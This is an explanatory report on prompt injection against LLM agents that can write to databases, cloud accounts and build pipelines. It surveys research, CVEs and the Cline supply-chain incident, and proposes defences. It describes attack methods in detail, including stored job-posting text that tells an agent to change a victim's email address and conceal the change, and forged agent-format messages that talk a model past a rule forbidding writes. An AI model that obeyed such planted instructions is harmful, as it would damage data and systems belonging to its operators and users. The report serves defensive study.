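# Prompt injection and infrastructure damage when language models have write access

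## What is prompt injection, and what changes when the model can write?

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model. The attacker writes text that the model will read, and the text makes the model follow the attacker's instructions instead of those of its user or its operator (the organisation that runs the software). The term dates from 2022, when a successful attack usually produced a bad reply from a chatbot. Since then, developers have connected models to databases, cloud accounts and payment systems by building agents, in which software runs a model in a loop and carries out the actions it requests. An agent has write access if it can create, change or delete data or resources outside the model. An attacker who controls such an agent's instructions can damage systems they could never log in to.

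### The agent loop

A language model takes in text and produces text. It cannot query a database or delete a file, and Anthropic's *How tool use works*, part of the developer documentation for the Claude models, is explicit that the model "never runs anything on its own". Ordinary software does the running, in a cycle:

1. The software assembles the context, which is all the text the model will see: the operator's standing instructions, a description of each available tool, and the user's message.
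2. The model produces either a final answer or a tool call. A tool call is a structured request that names a function and gives its arguments, for instance "look up order" and the number 1042.
3. The software reads the arguments and runs the function.
4. The software adds the result to the context as more text and sends everything back to the model.
5. The cycle repeats from the second step until the model responds without a tool call.

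*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the same cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, including how text reaches the model. Before each pass, the system converts the whole context into a single sequence of tokens, integers that stand for words or fragments of words. That sequence includes the operator's rules, the user's question and the contents of a file that a tool has just opened. Each new context begins with an exact copy of the old one, so a sentence from a web page read early in a task can still influence the model many steps later, unless the software has condensed the history.

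The software that executes a tool call holds the authority to carry it out. The model supplies a function name and some arguments, while the program that runs the query holds the database password. Limits on one tool do not carry over to the next. Codex confines its own shell tool to a sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts which files and network addresses a program can reach. Many agents also get tools from MCP (Model Context Protocol) servers, programs that offer functions to a model through a common standard. Bolin notes that these tools run outside the Codex sandbox and have to enforce their own limits. An agent's output includes the changes its tool calls make as well as its closing message, so a user who reads only the message may not learn that a record was deleted.

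### Direct and indirect injection

Researchers separate two forms of the attack by where the hostile text enters. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, write the context as C = ⟨s, u, d⟩, where s is the operator's system prompt, u is the user's message, and d is everything the software fetches during the task, such as documents, web pages, tool results and stored memories. A model that behaves as intended takes instructions from s and u and treats d only as information. In direct prompt injection, the user is the attacker and puts the hostile text in u. In indirect prompt injection, a third party plants it in material that later becomes part of d. The attack succeeds if the model's response serves the attacker's objective and goes against the rules in s or the user's intent. Models generate text partly at random, so a hostile passage that fails once may work on the next attempt.

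Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, introduced indirect prompt injection. Once an application retrieves outside text for its model, an attacker can put instructions in a web page, an email or a comment in a code repository, without any access to the application. Summers, Mohammed and Wu (2025), in *Please Don't Kill My Vibe*, give an example involving a database. A merchant writes an instruction into the description of a tea on sale, and an agent that was only asked to summarise products reads it and deletes the table of users. The distinction between direct and indirect injection is less clear when a user pastes text from an attacker's website into the chat, because the attacker's words then arrive in the message that the model should trust.

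Jailbreaking overlaps with prompt injection but is a different attack. A jailbreak works against the model's safety training to obtain content the model has learned to refuse. Prompt injection overrides the instructions of an application or a user, and the attacker may want something ordinary. For example, an attacker might inject a command to delete old orders, which the operator might also issue for legitimate reasons. Training a model to recognise harmful content is therefore of limited help, because the command is harmful due to who wrote it.

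Damianakis and Psounis summarise the ranking that several vendors publish: the system prompt outranks the operator's instructions, which outrank the user's message, while tool results, retrieved documents and web pages have no authority. Prompt injection violates this ranking. The vendors train models to respect it, but nothing in how the models are built enforces it.

### The comparison with SQL injection

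Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, an attack that security engineers have known about for nearly 30 years. SQL is the language programs use to send commands to most databases. A poorly written website might build a command by pasting a visitor's surname into the middle of a line of SQL. If the visitor types punctuation that ends the surname early, followed by a command, the database executes the visitor's command along with the website's.

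Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection. The website first sends the command with a placeholder for the surname, and the database parses that command, which fixes its structure. The surname goes into the placeholder only afterwards, so if a visitor types a command into the surname field, the database handles it as text. Because this fix does not depend on recognising an attack, it works even on hostile input that no one has seen before.

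In December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warned in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* against expecting to fix prompt injection the way developers fixed SQL injection. The post grants that the two attacks look alike. A recruiter's system might instruct a model to score a CV, and a candidate might hide a sentence in the CV telling the model to approve it. Data then becomes an instruction, as in SQL injection. But a database can handle commands and values separately, and a parameterised query ensures that it does. Inside a language model "there is only ever 'next token'", because the model predicts a likely continuation of the whole text so far. Developers can train a model to favour some passages, or mark others as data, but the underlying mechanism still doesn't separate instructions from data. The post concludes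 that there is a good chance no one will ever mitigate prompt injection as thoroughly as SQL injection.

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) contrasts natural language with SQL, whose formal grammar lets a parser determine exactly where a command ends and a value begins. Natural language has no grammar that would do this. "Please cancel the order" may be an instruction, a quotation or a sentence in a customer's complaint, and only the context determines which. The paper groups prompt injection with older flaws in which control and data shared a channel, and summarizes their history as "detection lost and structure won". Engineers contained buffer overflows partly by marking regions of memory as non-executable, and malicious scripts in web pages by encoding user text before display.

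The software labels each passage a model receives as coming from the system, the user or a tool, but a passage's style can outweigh its label in the model's internal activity. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) wrapped identical passages of web text in different role labels and trained a simple classifier to infer the label from that activity. Because the wording never varied, the classifier could learn only the effect of the label. They then applied it to a conversation in which text written in the style of the model's private reasoning was labelled as coming from the user. The classifier still put the average probability that this text was the model's own reasoning at 85%.

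The confusion also predicted whether attacks succeeded. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent send out secret data, the success rate rose from 2% where the measured confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest. That is a correlation, but Ye and colleagues also tested for causation. They forged passages of reasoning that justified a forbidden request, then reworded them to keep the argument but remove the model's characteristic style. The rewording cut the success rate from 61% to 10%. These tests covered models up to OpenAI's GPT-5, and the percentages will differ for newer ones. For a system designer, the more important finding is that a role label is only one of several cues that influence the model, and an attacker controls the others.

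Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, ask whether better training could ever close the gap completely. Their standard is that decisions such as whether to call a tool may depend on what untrusted text means, but never on irrelevant features of its encoding, such as odd spelling or a string of meaningless characters at the end. They prove that no mechanism working only inside the model's shared processing can guarantee this. One step of the proof concerns telling trusted from untrusted text by its internal representation. If the two are equally common, the lowest possible error rate is

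½ × (1 − TV),

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far the two sets of representations differ, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). At a TV of 0.98 the best classifier still errs 1% of the time. An attacker does not write average text, either, and can search for wording that falls in the overlap.

The theorem is weaker than its subject suggests. It assumes, rather than proves, the overlap in the model's deeper layers, where decisions form, though the role-label experiments make this assumption plausible. It also does not show how often attacks succeed in practice. Its most useful part is the list of designs it does not apply to, including any system where a separate program outside the model decides whether a tool call may go ahead.

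### The confused deputy

If no one can reliably keep hostile instructions away from the model, engineers still need to consider what its tools will do for whoever is in control. In the NCSC post, David C suggests treating the agent as a confused deputy rather than comparing prompt injection with code injection. "Confused deputy" is an old term for a program tricked into using its legitimate authority for someone who lacks that authority. Engineers can usually fix an ordinary confused deputy, for example by making it check whom it is acting for. David C calls a language model "inherently confusable" because it cannot reliably make that check.

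The label comes with a rule for estimating the damage, which is to assume the worst that an attacker with direct access to the agent's tools could do. David C also repeats a rule of thumb from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. For example, a company that would not give a stranger its database password should not give it to a model that is reading the stranger's email.

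Ordinary access checks will not catch prompt injection, because the database receives a valid credential and a well-formed command, and executes it. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, observes that a combination of actions can harm an agent system even when the agent had permission to take each one. Narisetty and colleagues accordingly classify injection in an agent with tools as an authorisation problem, whereas earlier defences treated it as a content problem.

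### Theft, corruption and loss of service

Security engineers divide harm to a system into loss of confidentiality (someone reads what they should not), loss of integrity (data or settings become wrong) and loss of availability (the system or its data can no longer be used). Much of the advice on prompt injection concerns confidentiality. Under one widely used working rule, an agent is unsafe once it combines private data, exposure to untrusted text and a channel through which data can leave. An agent doesn't need that channel to destroy data, so one cut off from the internet can still empty a database it is connected to. Unlike data theft, deletion can be undone with a good backup.

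In *MATRA*, Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues (2026) rated these harms separately for a modelled case in which a developer's agent maintains a booking platform and answers its support email. In the theft scenario, a hostile customer must steer the agent and also get the records out. Cutting the agent's command-line tool off from the network left the risk at "very high" because the agent could still send records through its messaging tools. In another scenario, the agent corrupts booking records. A read-only database role lowered that risk from "high" to "moderate" by preventing the agent from changing the records, but it would not prevent the theft, which requires only reading. The ratings are expert judgements on coarse scales, not measured frequencies, but the mechanism behind each is easy to check.

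In the corruption scenario, a developer made a routine request, and the model wrote an update command without the clause that limits it to certain rows, so the command changed every row. No attacker was involved, but a permission restriction that blocks an injected command also blocks this one.

### Excessive agency

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation that publishes ranked lists of software risks, defines excessive agency as the vulnerability that lets unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated model output cause damaging actions. The definition, in *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, applies whatever the trigger, such as an injection, a compromised fellow agent or a plain error. OWASP attributes the vulnerability to excessive functionality, excessive permissions, excessive autonomy or a combination of these. Functionality is excessive when an agent that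 only needs to read documents gets a tool that can also delete them. Permissions are excessive when a tool meant for reading connects to the database under an identity that can also insert, update and delete. Autonomy is excessive when an application deletes a user's files without asking for confirmation.

In the August 2026 edition of OWASP's list, excessive agency rose from sixth place to third. Prompt injection stayed first, although Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that it would have missed the top ten on recorded incidents alone. OWASP says few injections reach the public record because teams work hard to stop them. That may be right, but the count would also be low if attackers had seldom tried. The ranking of excessive agency has stronger support. In OWASP's (2026) announcement of the edition, Michael Bargury of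 the security company Zenity, a supporter of the project, called it the risk on which expert opinion and the incident data agree most clearly.

### The shop example

The rest of this report uses an invented online shop as its main example. The shop has 200,000 customers and 2,000,000 orders in one database. A support agent reads customers' tickets, looks up their orders and drafts replies. To avoid building a separate tool for each kind of request, the developers gave the agent a single tool that runs any SQL the model produces. The tool's credential has owner rights to every table, so the tool can delete whole tables as well as change rows. The agent also has a token for the shop's cloud account, left over from an earlier maintenance task, that lets it delete the database backups. Every tool call runs immediately, without a check by a person or other software.

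All three of OWASP's roots are present, and each corresponds to safeguards that the shop lacks.

| Root | In the shop | Missing safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Excessive functionality | One tool accepts any SQL; a support agent can reach cloud administration | Narrow tools, such as one that looks up a single order; parameter validation, meaning a check by ordinary code that the arguments are allowed; no cloud tool |
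| Excessive permissions | The credential owns every table; the token can delete backups | Least privilege, meaning only the permissions the present task needs; a separate identity for backups; a sandbox that blocks the cloud provider's address |
| Excessive autonomy | Every call runs immediately | Human approval for high-impact changes; authorisation checks in the database and cloud service; limits on the number of changes |

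The attacker in this example needs no password and no flaw in the database software. Anyone who can open a support ticket can put text in front of the model, and the shop cannot prevent this, because reading tickets is the agent's job. If the model then turns the text into SQL, the database will run it with the table owner's permissions. The backup token widens the blast radius, which is everything an attacker can damage, directly or through other systems, once one component follows the attacker's instructions. Without the token, the shop could lose its 2,000,000 orders in the morning and restore most of them by the evening, but with it the same ticket could lead to the deletion of the backups too.

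## How does injected text become a change to a database?

A shop's database treats a hostile support ticket as text, so the ticket is harmless until an agent reads it and writes a query in response. In *From Prompt Injections to SQL Injection Attacks*, Pedro, Carreira and colleagues (2025) traced this process from the stored text to the altered record. They use the term prompt-to-SQL injection for a prompt injection that makes a model generate harmful SQL. Their study first appeared as a preprint in 2023, so its models are old, but the process does not depend on a particular model.

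### From a job posting to a changed email address

The researchers built a job marketplace whose database had one table of users and one of job postings. Users could add postings through a web form, and a chatbot answered questions about the postings. The chatbot used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and LangChain, a popular library for connecting language models to data sources. Its database connection had permission to run any SQL statement on any table.

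In the most elaborate attack, the attacker wants to take over another user's account by replacing that user's email address with their own. The site would then send password-recovery messages to the attacker. The attack runs as follows:

1. The attacker submits a job posting through the ordinary form. The description contains instructions for the model, and the site saves it like any other posting.
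2. Later, a different user asks the chatbot for the descriptions of all job postings.
3. The agent runs a SELECT query, which reads data, on the table of postings. The software adds the results to the context, including the attacker's text.
4. The model treats that text as a new task. It requests an UPDATE query that changes the victim's email address, and the software runs it.
5. The agent repeats its first query and gives the user a normal list of jobs, leaving out the attacker's posting.

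The planted text imitates the format in which LangChain and the model exchange messages. LangChain's agents label each piece of text, for instance as a thought, an action or a final answer. The attacker writes some of these labels into the job description so that the user's question looks finished. The attacker then adds a new question requesting the change of address and a claim that the database administrator has approved such queries. The attacker cannot predict what the user will ask, so the text ends by directing the model back to "the original question" without stating it.

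The user who triggered the attack sees a correct list of jobs, and the victim took no part in the conversation. In the shop, the same attack would need only one ticket and would change one of 200,000 customer records while the support team saw an ordinary draft reply.

### What the success rates measure

Pedro and colleagues selected seven attacks and ran each one 30 times. Where possible, they used two types of chatbot, a chain that runs one query per question and an agent that can run several.

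| Attack | Where the hostile text enters | Chain | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete a table | User's message | 100% | 100% |
| Change a record | User's message | 100% | 100% |
| Copy out a table | User's message | 100% | 100% |
| Delete a table despite a rule against writing | User's message | 100% | 100% |
| Read another user's data despite a rule | User's message | 100% | 100% |
| Make the chatbot report that there are no jobs | Stored job posting | 100% | 60% |
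| Change an email address and hide it | Stored job posting | Not possible | 100% |

These figures measure how reliably a finished attack works rather than how often an attacker's first attempt succeeds. The researchers chose the seven from a larger number of attempts. They also used the same text in each of the 30 runs and set the model's randomness to its minimum, so the runs were nearly identical. But an attacker can also test different versions beforehand and needs only one that works.

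The peer-reviewed version of the study, *Prompt-to-SQL Injections in LLM-Integrated Web Applications* (Pedro, Coimbra and colleagues, 2025), reports the same rates from 20 runs each on a newer release of LangChain. It also reproduces the attacks on LlamaIndex, a similar library.

### Why the rule against writing failed

The first three attacks in the table needed no trickery. LangChain's default prompt did not restrict the SQL that the model could write, so a plain request to delete a database table was enough. The researchers then added a rule telling the model to perform only SELECT operations and, if asked for a change, to write a refusal word in place of the query.

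The rule had some effect, since the model refused when the researchers told it to ignore its instructions and delete the table of users. They got past the rule with a longer message that gave the model a new role, claimed permission for debugging, and included an invented record of the same command running successfully, laid out in LangChain's own format. The message then repeated the request word for word, and the model continued the pattern and wrote the command.

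The rule was just another passage in the model's context, and other passages could override it. LangChain marked the question, the query and the result with plain-text labels, which an attacker could also type. The rule made the model less likely to write a forbidden command, but any such command would still run because the database connection was unchanged.

A second rule, meant to protect privacy, gave the model the logged-in user's ID number and forbade queries about anyone else. When user 1 asked for user 2's email address, the model wrote a query that no row could match, so the database returned nothing. When user 1 claimed to be user 2, the model dropped the restriction. Pedro and colleagues knew of no way to write a prompt provably secure against every input.

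### Why an agent is more exposed than a chain

In a chain, the software sends the model the user's question and a description of the tables, and the model writes one query. The software runs the query and returns the results, which the model uses to write an answer. Text planted in a job posting therefore reaches the model only after the query has run. The planted text can corrupt the answer, as in the attack that hid every job from users, but it cannot cause another query.

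An agent can respond to results with another query, and the email attack depends on this. The agent is more exposed because deceiving it can lead to an action, although it was not easier to fool in general. In 40% of runs, it resisted the attack meant to hide the jobs, either leaving out the hostile posting or listing it alongside the others.

Limiting a chatbot to one query does not stop direct attacks, because a hostile user's message arrives before the model writes the query. The limit also does not cover any other tools the chatbot has. Park's *Unveiling AI Agent Vulnerabilities Part IV* describes a demonstration by the security company Trend Micro in which a customer service representative asks for a summary of a purchase record. Text hidden in the record makes the system send a phishing email to staff instead. Park gives no success rates, so the demonstration shows only that the attack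 is possible.

### Other models, real applications and later tests

The preprint covered seven models, including GPT-4, Google's PaLM 2 and Meta's Llama 2, all now outdated. Two were too unreliable to run as agents. The email attack worked fully on GPT-3.5 and on Vicuna, an open model. On PaLM 2 and Llama 2, the address changed, but the model either revealed the attack in its answer or repeated the update endlessly. The researchers attributed this to the models' difficulty in following complex instructions, rather than to any recognition of the attack.

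The email attack failed against GPT-4 in the preprint but succeeded in the 2025 version. A failed attack is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe, since the next attempt may use more effective text.

For the 2025 version, the team also hired two security analysts to attack five open-source applications installed on local machines, giving each analyst up to three hours per application. The analysts succeeded in 22 of the 23 possible combinations of attack and target across the applications and the two OpenAI models. A small model that the researchers had trained to write attacks succeeded in 11, mostly against GPT-3.5.

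An application's design mattered more than its model. One application, Na2SQL, ran exactly one query per question, which ruled out the email attack. Another, Dataherald, blocked write queries in its code, which ruled out both the email attack and direct deletion. The analysts still made both applications give false answers.

In *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation*, Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian (2026) tried techniques similar to those of Pedro and colleagues on newer models and found that they no longer worked. The researchers did not try to improve the wording, however, so the result shows only that simple, well-known phrasing fails on these models.

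Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a closer equivalent of the stored attack in *Data Agents Under Attack*. They planted SQL in places such as table cells and column comments, then had the data agent DB-GPT work on the tables. With 25 variants per model, the attack succeeded 48% of the time on GPT-5.2, 44% on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and 24% on both Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2. The same type of attack succeeded 24% of the time on Google's commercial BigQuery agent and never on the one from Databricks.

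Wang and colleagues counted any unauthorised effect as a success, even one confined to a single reply, so fewer of these attacks may have changed data. But they fixed the hostile text before the test began, whereas a real attacker could adjust it after each failure. The stored attack still worked on the models tested, though less reliably than before. Developers have since released stronger models, and these results do not show how well those resist.

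### Which defences stopped which attacks

Pedro and colleagues reproduced all seven attacks in a bookstore application with about 212,000 books and 2 million reviews, planting the stored attacks in product reviews. They then tested four defences on the same application.

- **Database permissions.** The chatbot gets its own database connection, which can only read. This stopped all four attacks that change data, including the email attack. The model can still write an UPDATE query, but the database rejects it.
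- **Query rewriting.** A program alters each query so that it sees only the current user's rows in sensitive tables. This stopped the two attacks that read other people's data, and took about 2 milliseconds per query.
- **Preloading.** The application puts the user's own data into the prompt in advance, so the model has less need to query the database. This stopped the same two attacks, but large amounts of data make the prompt slow and expensive.
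- **A guard model.** A second model inspects the results of each query before the first model sees them. This stopped both attacks that used stored text, and took about 0.4 seconds per check.

Each attack in the set was stopped by at least one of these defences. Only the guard stopped the attack that hid the jobs, because that attack uses no forbidden query. The 2025 version replaced database permissions with a program that lets only SELECT queries through, since a library such as LangChain cannot set permissions inside the database. This program stopped the same four attacks.

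The guard's performance depended heavily on its input. A guard based on GPT-3.5 caught 55% of 60 attacks by the hired analysts when it received only the query results. It caught all 60 when it also received the user's question and wrote a line of reasoning first, and it raised no false alarms on 150 harmless results. On a larger set of 1,120 attacks, it caught 99.55%, missing about five.

Those five misses matter when a single query can delete a table. The true miss rate is probably higher, because the analysts wrote their attacks for unprotected applications and had no reason to try to fool a guard. A read-only connection blocks writes without having to recognise attacks, but it suits only a chatbot that doesn't need to write. The shop's support agent could use one, because it only looks up orders and drafts replies.

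Parameterised queries do not help when the model writes the whole query, because no developer has fixed the command in advance. Pedro and colleagues therefore recommend that developers write the queries themselves, or offer the model a set of narrow functions, instead of letting it generate SQL. Summers and colleagues point out, however, that such designs require developers to predict all the data that future tasks will need.

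### The same route into other systems

Databases are one of several components that act on what a model writes. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian describe the model as a carrier that takes an attacker's influence into parts of a web application that have been weak points for decades. In their account, the weakness usually predates the model, which gives the attacker a new way to reach it.

| What the model supplies | What acts on it | Possible result | Basis |
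|---|---|---|---|
| A database query | SQL engine | Changed or deleted records | Published cases |
| An argument for a command | Operating-system shell | Unintended commands, run with the tool's privileges | Published cases |
| Template code | Template engine, which builds pages from code and data | Attacker's code running on the server | Published cases |
| A record number | Internal service that does not check who is asking | Access to other people's records | Published cases |
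| A web address | Tool that fetches pages from inside the network | Requests to internal administrative services | The researchers' own test |

Prompt injection can let an attacker exploit a server they cannot connect to. Researchers at the security company Snyk found a flaw in an MCP server that ran command-line instructions for Amazon's cloud platform. Anyone who could call the server could append a command of their own. Such servers often run on a developer's machine, where an outsider cannot connect to them, but an attacker can put instructions in a file in a code repository. When the developer's coding assistant reads the file and later calls the server for a legitimate reason, the model adds the attacker's command to the call.

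The carrier description fits the MCP server case better than the job posting. The MCP server had a programming error that its developers could correct. In the job marketplace, the database and the connection worked as designed. Updating the software would not remove the weakness, which was the decision to run whatever SQL the model produced.

Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian tested the case in the last row of the table in April 2026 with TicketOracle, a concert website they built for the test. Its assistant had a single tool, which fetched any web address the model supplied. The same server ran an administrative service that accepted requests only from the server itself, so the assistant's tool could reach it even though an outsider could not.

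In one scenario, the attacker asked the assistant to fetch an internal address that deletes a user. Five of the seven models complied in all ten trials: Llama 3.3, Qwen3 Coder, DeepSeek R1, GPT-oss 120B and Gemini 3 Pro Preview. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 never did. The fetching tool appeared only to read pages, so a developer who classified tools by name would have missed that it gave the assistant write access. It did so because the administrative service deleted records in response to an ordinary page request.

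Refusals did not correspond to the amount of damage a request would do. GPT-oss never disclosed the internal user records but always deleted a user when asked. In a variant where the service returned an empty page, it deleted nothing, although the effect on the data would have been the same.

The researchers also added a rule to the prompt that listed the permitted addresses and told the model to refuse all others. The rule blocked all direct attacks on every model. They then planted instructions in a concert review, which the assistant read when an innocent user asked about the event. Without the rule, this attack succeeded in six of ten trials on Llama and five of ten on GPT-oss. With the rule, it succeeded in none of the trials on GPT-oss but in all ten on Llama. It never succeeded on the other five models, with or without the rule.

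The researchers also changed the planted text to include a false announcement that the list had grown, so Llama's increase does not prove that the rule made it more vulnerable. But a list of permitted addresses in a prompt can fail in the same way as the rule against writing SQL. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian recommend that the application build the address itself from a validated event number, so that the model never supplies one.

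Each trial in this test continued the same conversation, so the ten results are not independent. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, gave shorter and firmer refusals as the requests went on. A model's resistance on one route is also a poor guide to its resistance on another. GPT-5.2 had a perfect score in this test, but in Wang and colleagues' work, planted SQL succeeded against it more often than against any other model tested. In their test of planted program code, attacks succeeded least often against GPT-5.2, at 16%, and most often against DeepSeek-V3.2, at 68%.

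### Published advisories

The US government's National Vulnerability Database lists a weakness of this kind in LangChain, which is widely available software (*CVE-2024-8309*). The affected component turns questions into queries for graph databases, which store records as a network of linked items. Through prompt injection, an attacker could create, change or delete items, or delete all the data.

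Organisations disagree about how serious this is. INCIBE's *CVE-2024-8309* (2024), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists a severity score of 9.8 out of 10, which counts as critical. *CVE-2024-8309* from the software company Red Hat rates the same flaw as low, partly because LangChain's documentation already tells developers to restrict the component's database permissions. Red Hat's rating therefore depends on developers following that advice, while the 9.8 reflects what can happen when they don't. For an operator, the permissions on the actual database connection matter more than either rating.

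A second case involves Neuron, a framework for building agents in PHP. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-67510*, Neuron's tool for writing to MySQL databases ran any SQL it received. The tool used PHP's functions for prepared statements, which programmers normally use to parameterise queries, but these gave no protection because the caller supplied the entire statement. OSV's *CVE-2025-67510* (2025), an entry in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, gives a severity score of 9.4 and lists deleting whole tables among the possible results. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-67509*, even Neuron's supposedly read-only tool could write files to the database server.

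These advisories show that the software permits the damage, but not how often it has happened. In *Words Become SQL*, Pedro, Coimbra and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that public reports of attackers deleting customer databases this way are still rare. They attribute this to limited disclosure and to how new the systems are.

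## How does one bad write spread to other systems?

The attacks on the job marketplace went no further than the database that the chatbot could change directly. In a working business, other software copies the database, runs files from shared storage and acts on the records. A single write can therefore damage systems that the agent can't access. Engineers can estimate how far the damage could spread by drawing the systems as a graph and following the connections.

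### Blast radius as a graph

The graph has a node for each component, such as an agent or a build server, and for each resource, such as a file or a backup. An edge runs from A to B if A can change B, or if A can change something that B executes, trusts or reads as instructions. The blast radius of a node x is every node that a path from x leads to:

R(x) = {v : a directed path runs from x to v}

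To find every node reachable from x, an engineer starts at x and adds every node one edge away. The engineer then adds every node one edge further, and repeats this until no new nodes appear.

The second half of the edge definition covers connections that an ordinary permissions review misses. A review of the shop's support agent would list the database and the cloud account, but not a program that reads the database every night and acts on the contents. Whoever controls the agent can influence that program too.

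The graph shows what an attacker could reach, but any step may fail, for example because a model ignores the planted text. If the steps succeed independently, the chance of completing a path is the product of the chances of each step. A path of three steps that each work 80% of the time succeeds about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51). An attacker who can keep trying has a better chance of succeeding at least once, so a defender should plan for everything the attacker could reach.

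The shop already has a ticket, a support agent, a database and backups. Suppose it also has a standby copy of the database, which takes over if the main one fails, and a dispatch agent, which reads the notes on orders and books couriers. The edges are:

- ticket → support agent, which reads tickets
- support agent → database, through the owner's credential
- support agent → backups, through the leftover cloud token
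- database → standby copy, which repeats every change
- database → dispatch agent, which reads order notes
- dispatch agent → courier bookings

With all six edges in place, a hostile ticket can reach everything. The table shows what it can still reach after the shop removes only one edge.

| Edge removed | What a hostile ticket can still reach |
|---|---|
| Ticket → support agent | Nothing |
| Support agent → database | Support agent, backups |
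| Support agent → backups | Support agent, database, standby copy, dispatch agent, courier bookings |
| Database → standby copy | Everything except the standby copy |
| Database → dispatch agent | Support agent, database, standby copy, backups |
| Dispatch agent → courier bookings | Everything except courier bookings |

Only the first cut stops the attack entirely, but the shop would have to give up the agent to make it. The next most effective cut is a read-only database connection, which keeps the attacker from reaching four nodes. The attacker could still delete the backups, and the shop might not notice until it needed to restore from one.

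Removing the cloud token protects only one node, but that node determines whether the shop can recover, so the number of reachable nodes is a poor measure of harm. With both cuts, the ticket reaches only the support agent, which could still draft a misleading reply.

### Four ways of spreading

An agent with a password or token can do whatever that credential allows, whether it was given the credential or found it. *AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a study of attacks on personal agents, included a test payload that collected a machine's environment variables, where developers often keep keys. A credential found this way adds connections that no diagram of the system shows, because nobody intended the agent to have it.

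A bad write can spread through files that carry instructions for other programs, such as build scripts, configuration files, caches and software packages. An agent that alters one of these files needs no access to the program that uses it, because that program will later run the altered file with its own privileges. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) reports a simulated case in which an agent removed a security scan from a build script in response to a planted note that posed as a summary of its earlier work. Software built with that script afterwards would have skipped the scan.

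**Text that other agents read.** Zha and Wang (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, describe this route as three events in a fixed order:

tainted write → exposed read → high-risk action

An agent saves text that an attacker has influenced. Later, possibly after hours or days, the same agent or another one loads the text into its context and does something harmful within its normal permissions. In the shop, a false note on an order could make the dispatch agent send a parcel to the wrong address long after the support agent finished with the ticket.

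Zha and Wang built a program that searches an agent framework's source code for files that the agent can write and the framework later loads into a model's context. It found 31 across three open-source frameworks. They conclude that reading can be more dangerous than writing, which is a little strong because the attack needs both, and blocking either one stops it. But they do identify a gap in permission reviews, which usually treat reading as a risk only to confidentiality.

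A standby copy protects a business against broken hardware, but it repeats every change, including an attacker's deletion, often within seconds. A backup preserves an earlier state, so staff can restore the data from it unless the attacker can delete it too or the damage goes unnoticed for too long. If a company keeps backups for 14 days and an attacker alters a few records a day for 15 days before anyone notices, every remaining backup contains some of the false data. Corruption that goes unnoticed can therefore spread to more copies than a deletion that staff discover within minutes.

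### The Cline case

Cline is an open-source coding agent with more than 5 million installations. In February 2026, someone used a stolen credential to publish an altered version of its command-line program. Cline's *Post-mortem* and the account by Adnan Khan, the security researcher who found the flaw, describe the same route from a message on a public website to that credential (Khan's *Clinejection* has the technical detail):

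1. On 21 December 2025, Cline's maintainers added an agent to sort new issues, the bug reports and requests that people file on the code-hosting site GitHub. The agent used Claude Opus 4.5 and ran in GitHub Actions, a service that runs automated jobs on temporary machines. Anyone with a GitHub account could start the job by filing an issue. The job inserted the issue's title into the model's prompt, and the agent could run shell commands.
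2. An attacker could write a title that told the model to install a software package. Installation would run the attacker's script immediately, before the model could inspect it.
3. The triage job could not change Cline's code and held no publishing credentials. But it shared a build cache with the job that published a test version every night. A build cache stores components so that each job does not have to download them again.
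4. A job could not overwrite an existing cache entry. However, GitHub removed the least recently used entries as soon as a project's cache exceeded 10 GB, so the script could fill the cache with junk and then put altered files in place of the removed ones.
5. The nightly job would load the altered files and run the attacker's code. It held tokens for two marketplaces for editor extensions and for npm, a public registry of JavaScript packages. Those tokens could publish Cline's regular releases as well as the nightly ones.

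The graph is a single line: issue title, triage agent, cache, nightly job, publishing tokens, package, users' computers. Someone reviewing only the triage job's permissions would have found little to worry about. Willison (2026) notes that the job had no publishing secrets, which limited what an injection could do there, but that the shared cache provided a way around this limit. Removing the cache from the publishing jobs would have stopped the attack before it reached the publishing tokens, even if the model had obeyed every hostile title.

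GitHub had also made the attack easier a month before Cline added the agent. Until 20 November 2025, it cleared oversized caches only every 24 hours. Khan explains that when GitHub began clearing them immediately, an attacker could complete the replacement within one job.

#### What Khan demonstrated

Khan tested the first part of the attack on a separate copy of Cline's repository, using his own Anthropic account. Claude installed the supplied package in every attempt. Khan did not attack Cline's real repository. He based his description of the later steps on Cline's public configuration and his experience using the same cache technique against other projects.

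He reported the flaw privately on 1 January 2026 and tried three more times to reach the company. After receiving no substantive answer, he published his findings on 9 February. Cline removed the triage agent about 30 minutes later and began replacing its credentials.

#### What the attacker did

At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, an unknown party used Cline's npm token to publish version 2.3.0 of the command-line program. The package differed from the previous version only by an added instruction that installed OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, on the user's computer. Cline released a clean version at 11:23 a.m. and revoked the token, so the altered package was live for about eight hours.

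The Hacker News (2026) reports that the security company StepSecurity counted roughly 4,000 downloads in that time. This was ordinary traffic for the package, which usually gets around 90,000 downloads a week (AI Incident Database, *Incident 1680*). Fewer people may have been affected, because automated systems also download packages. Cline's editor extensions were unaffected.

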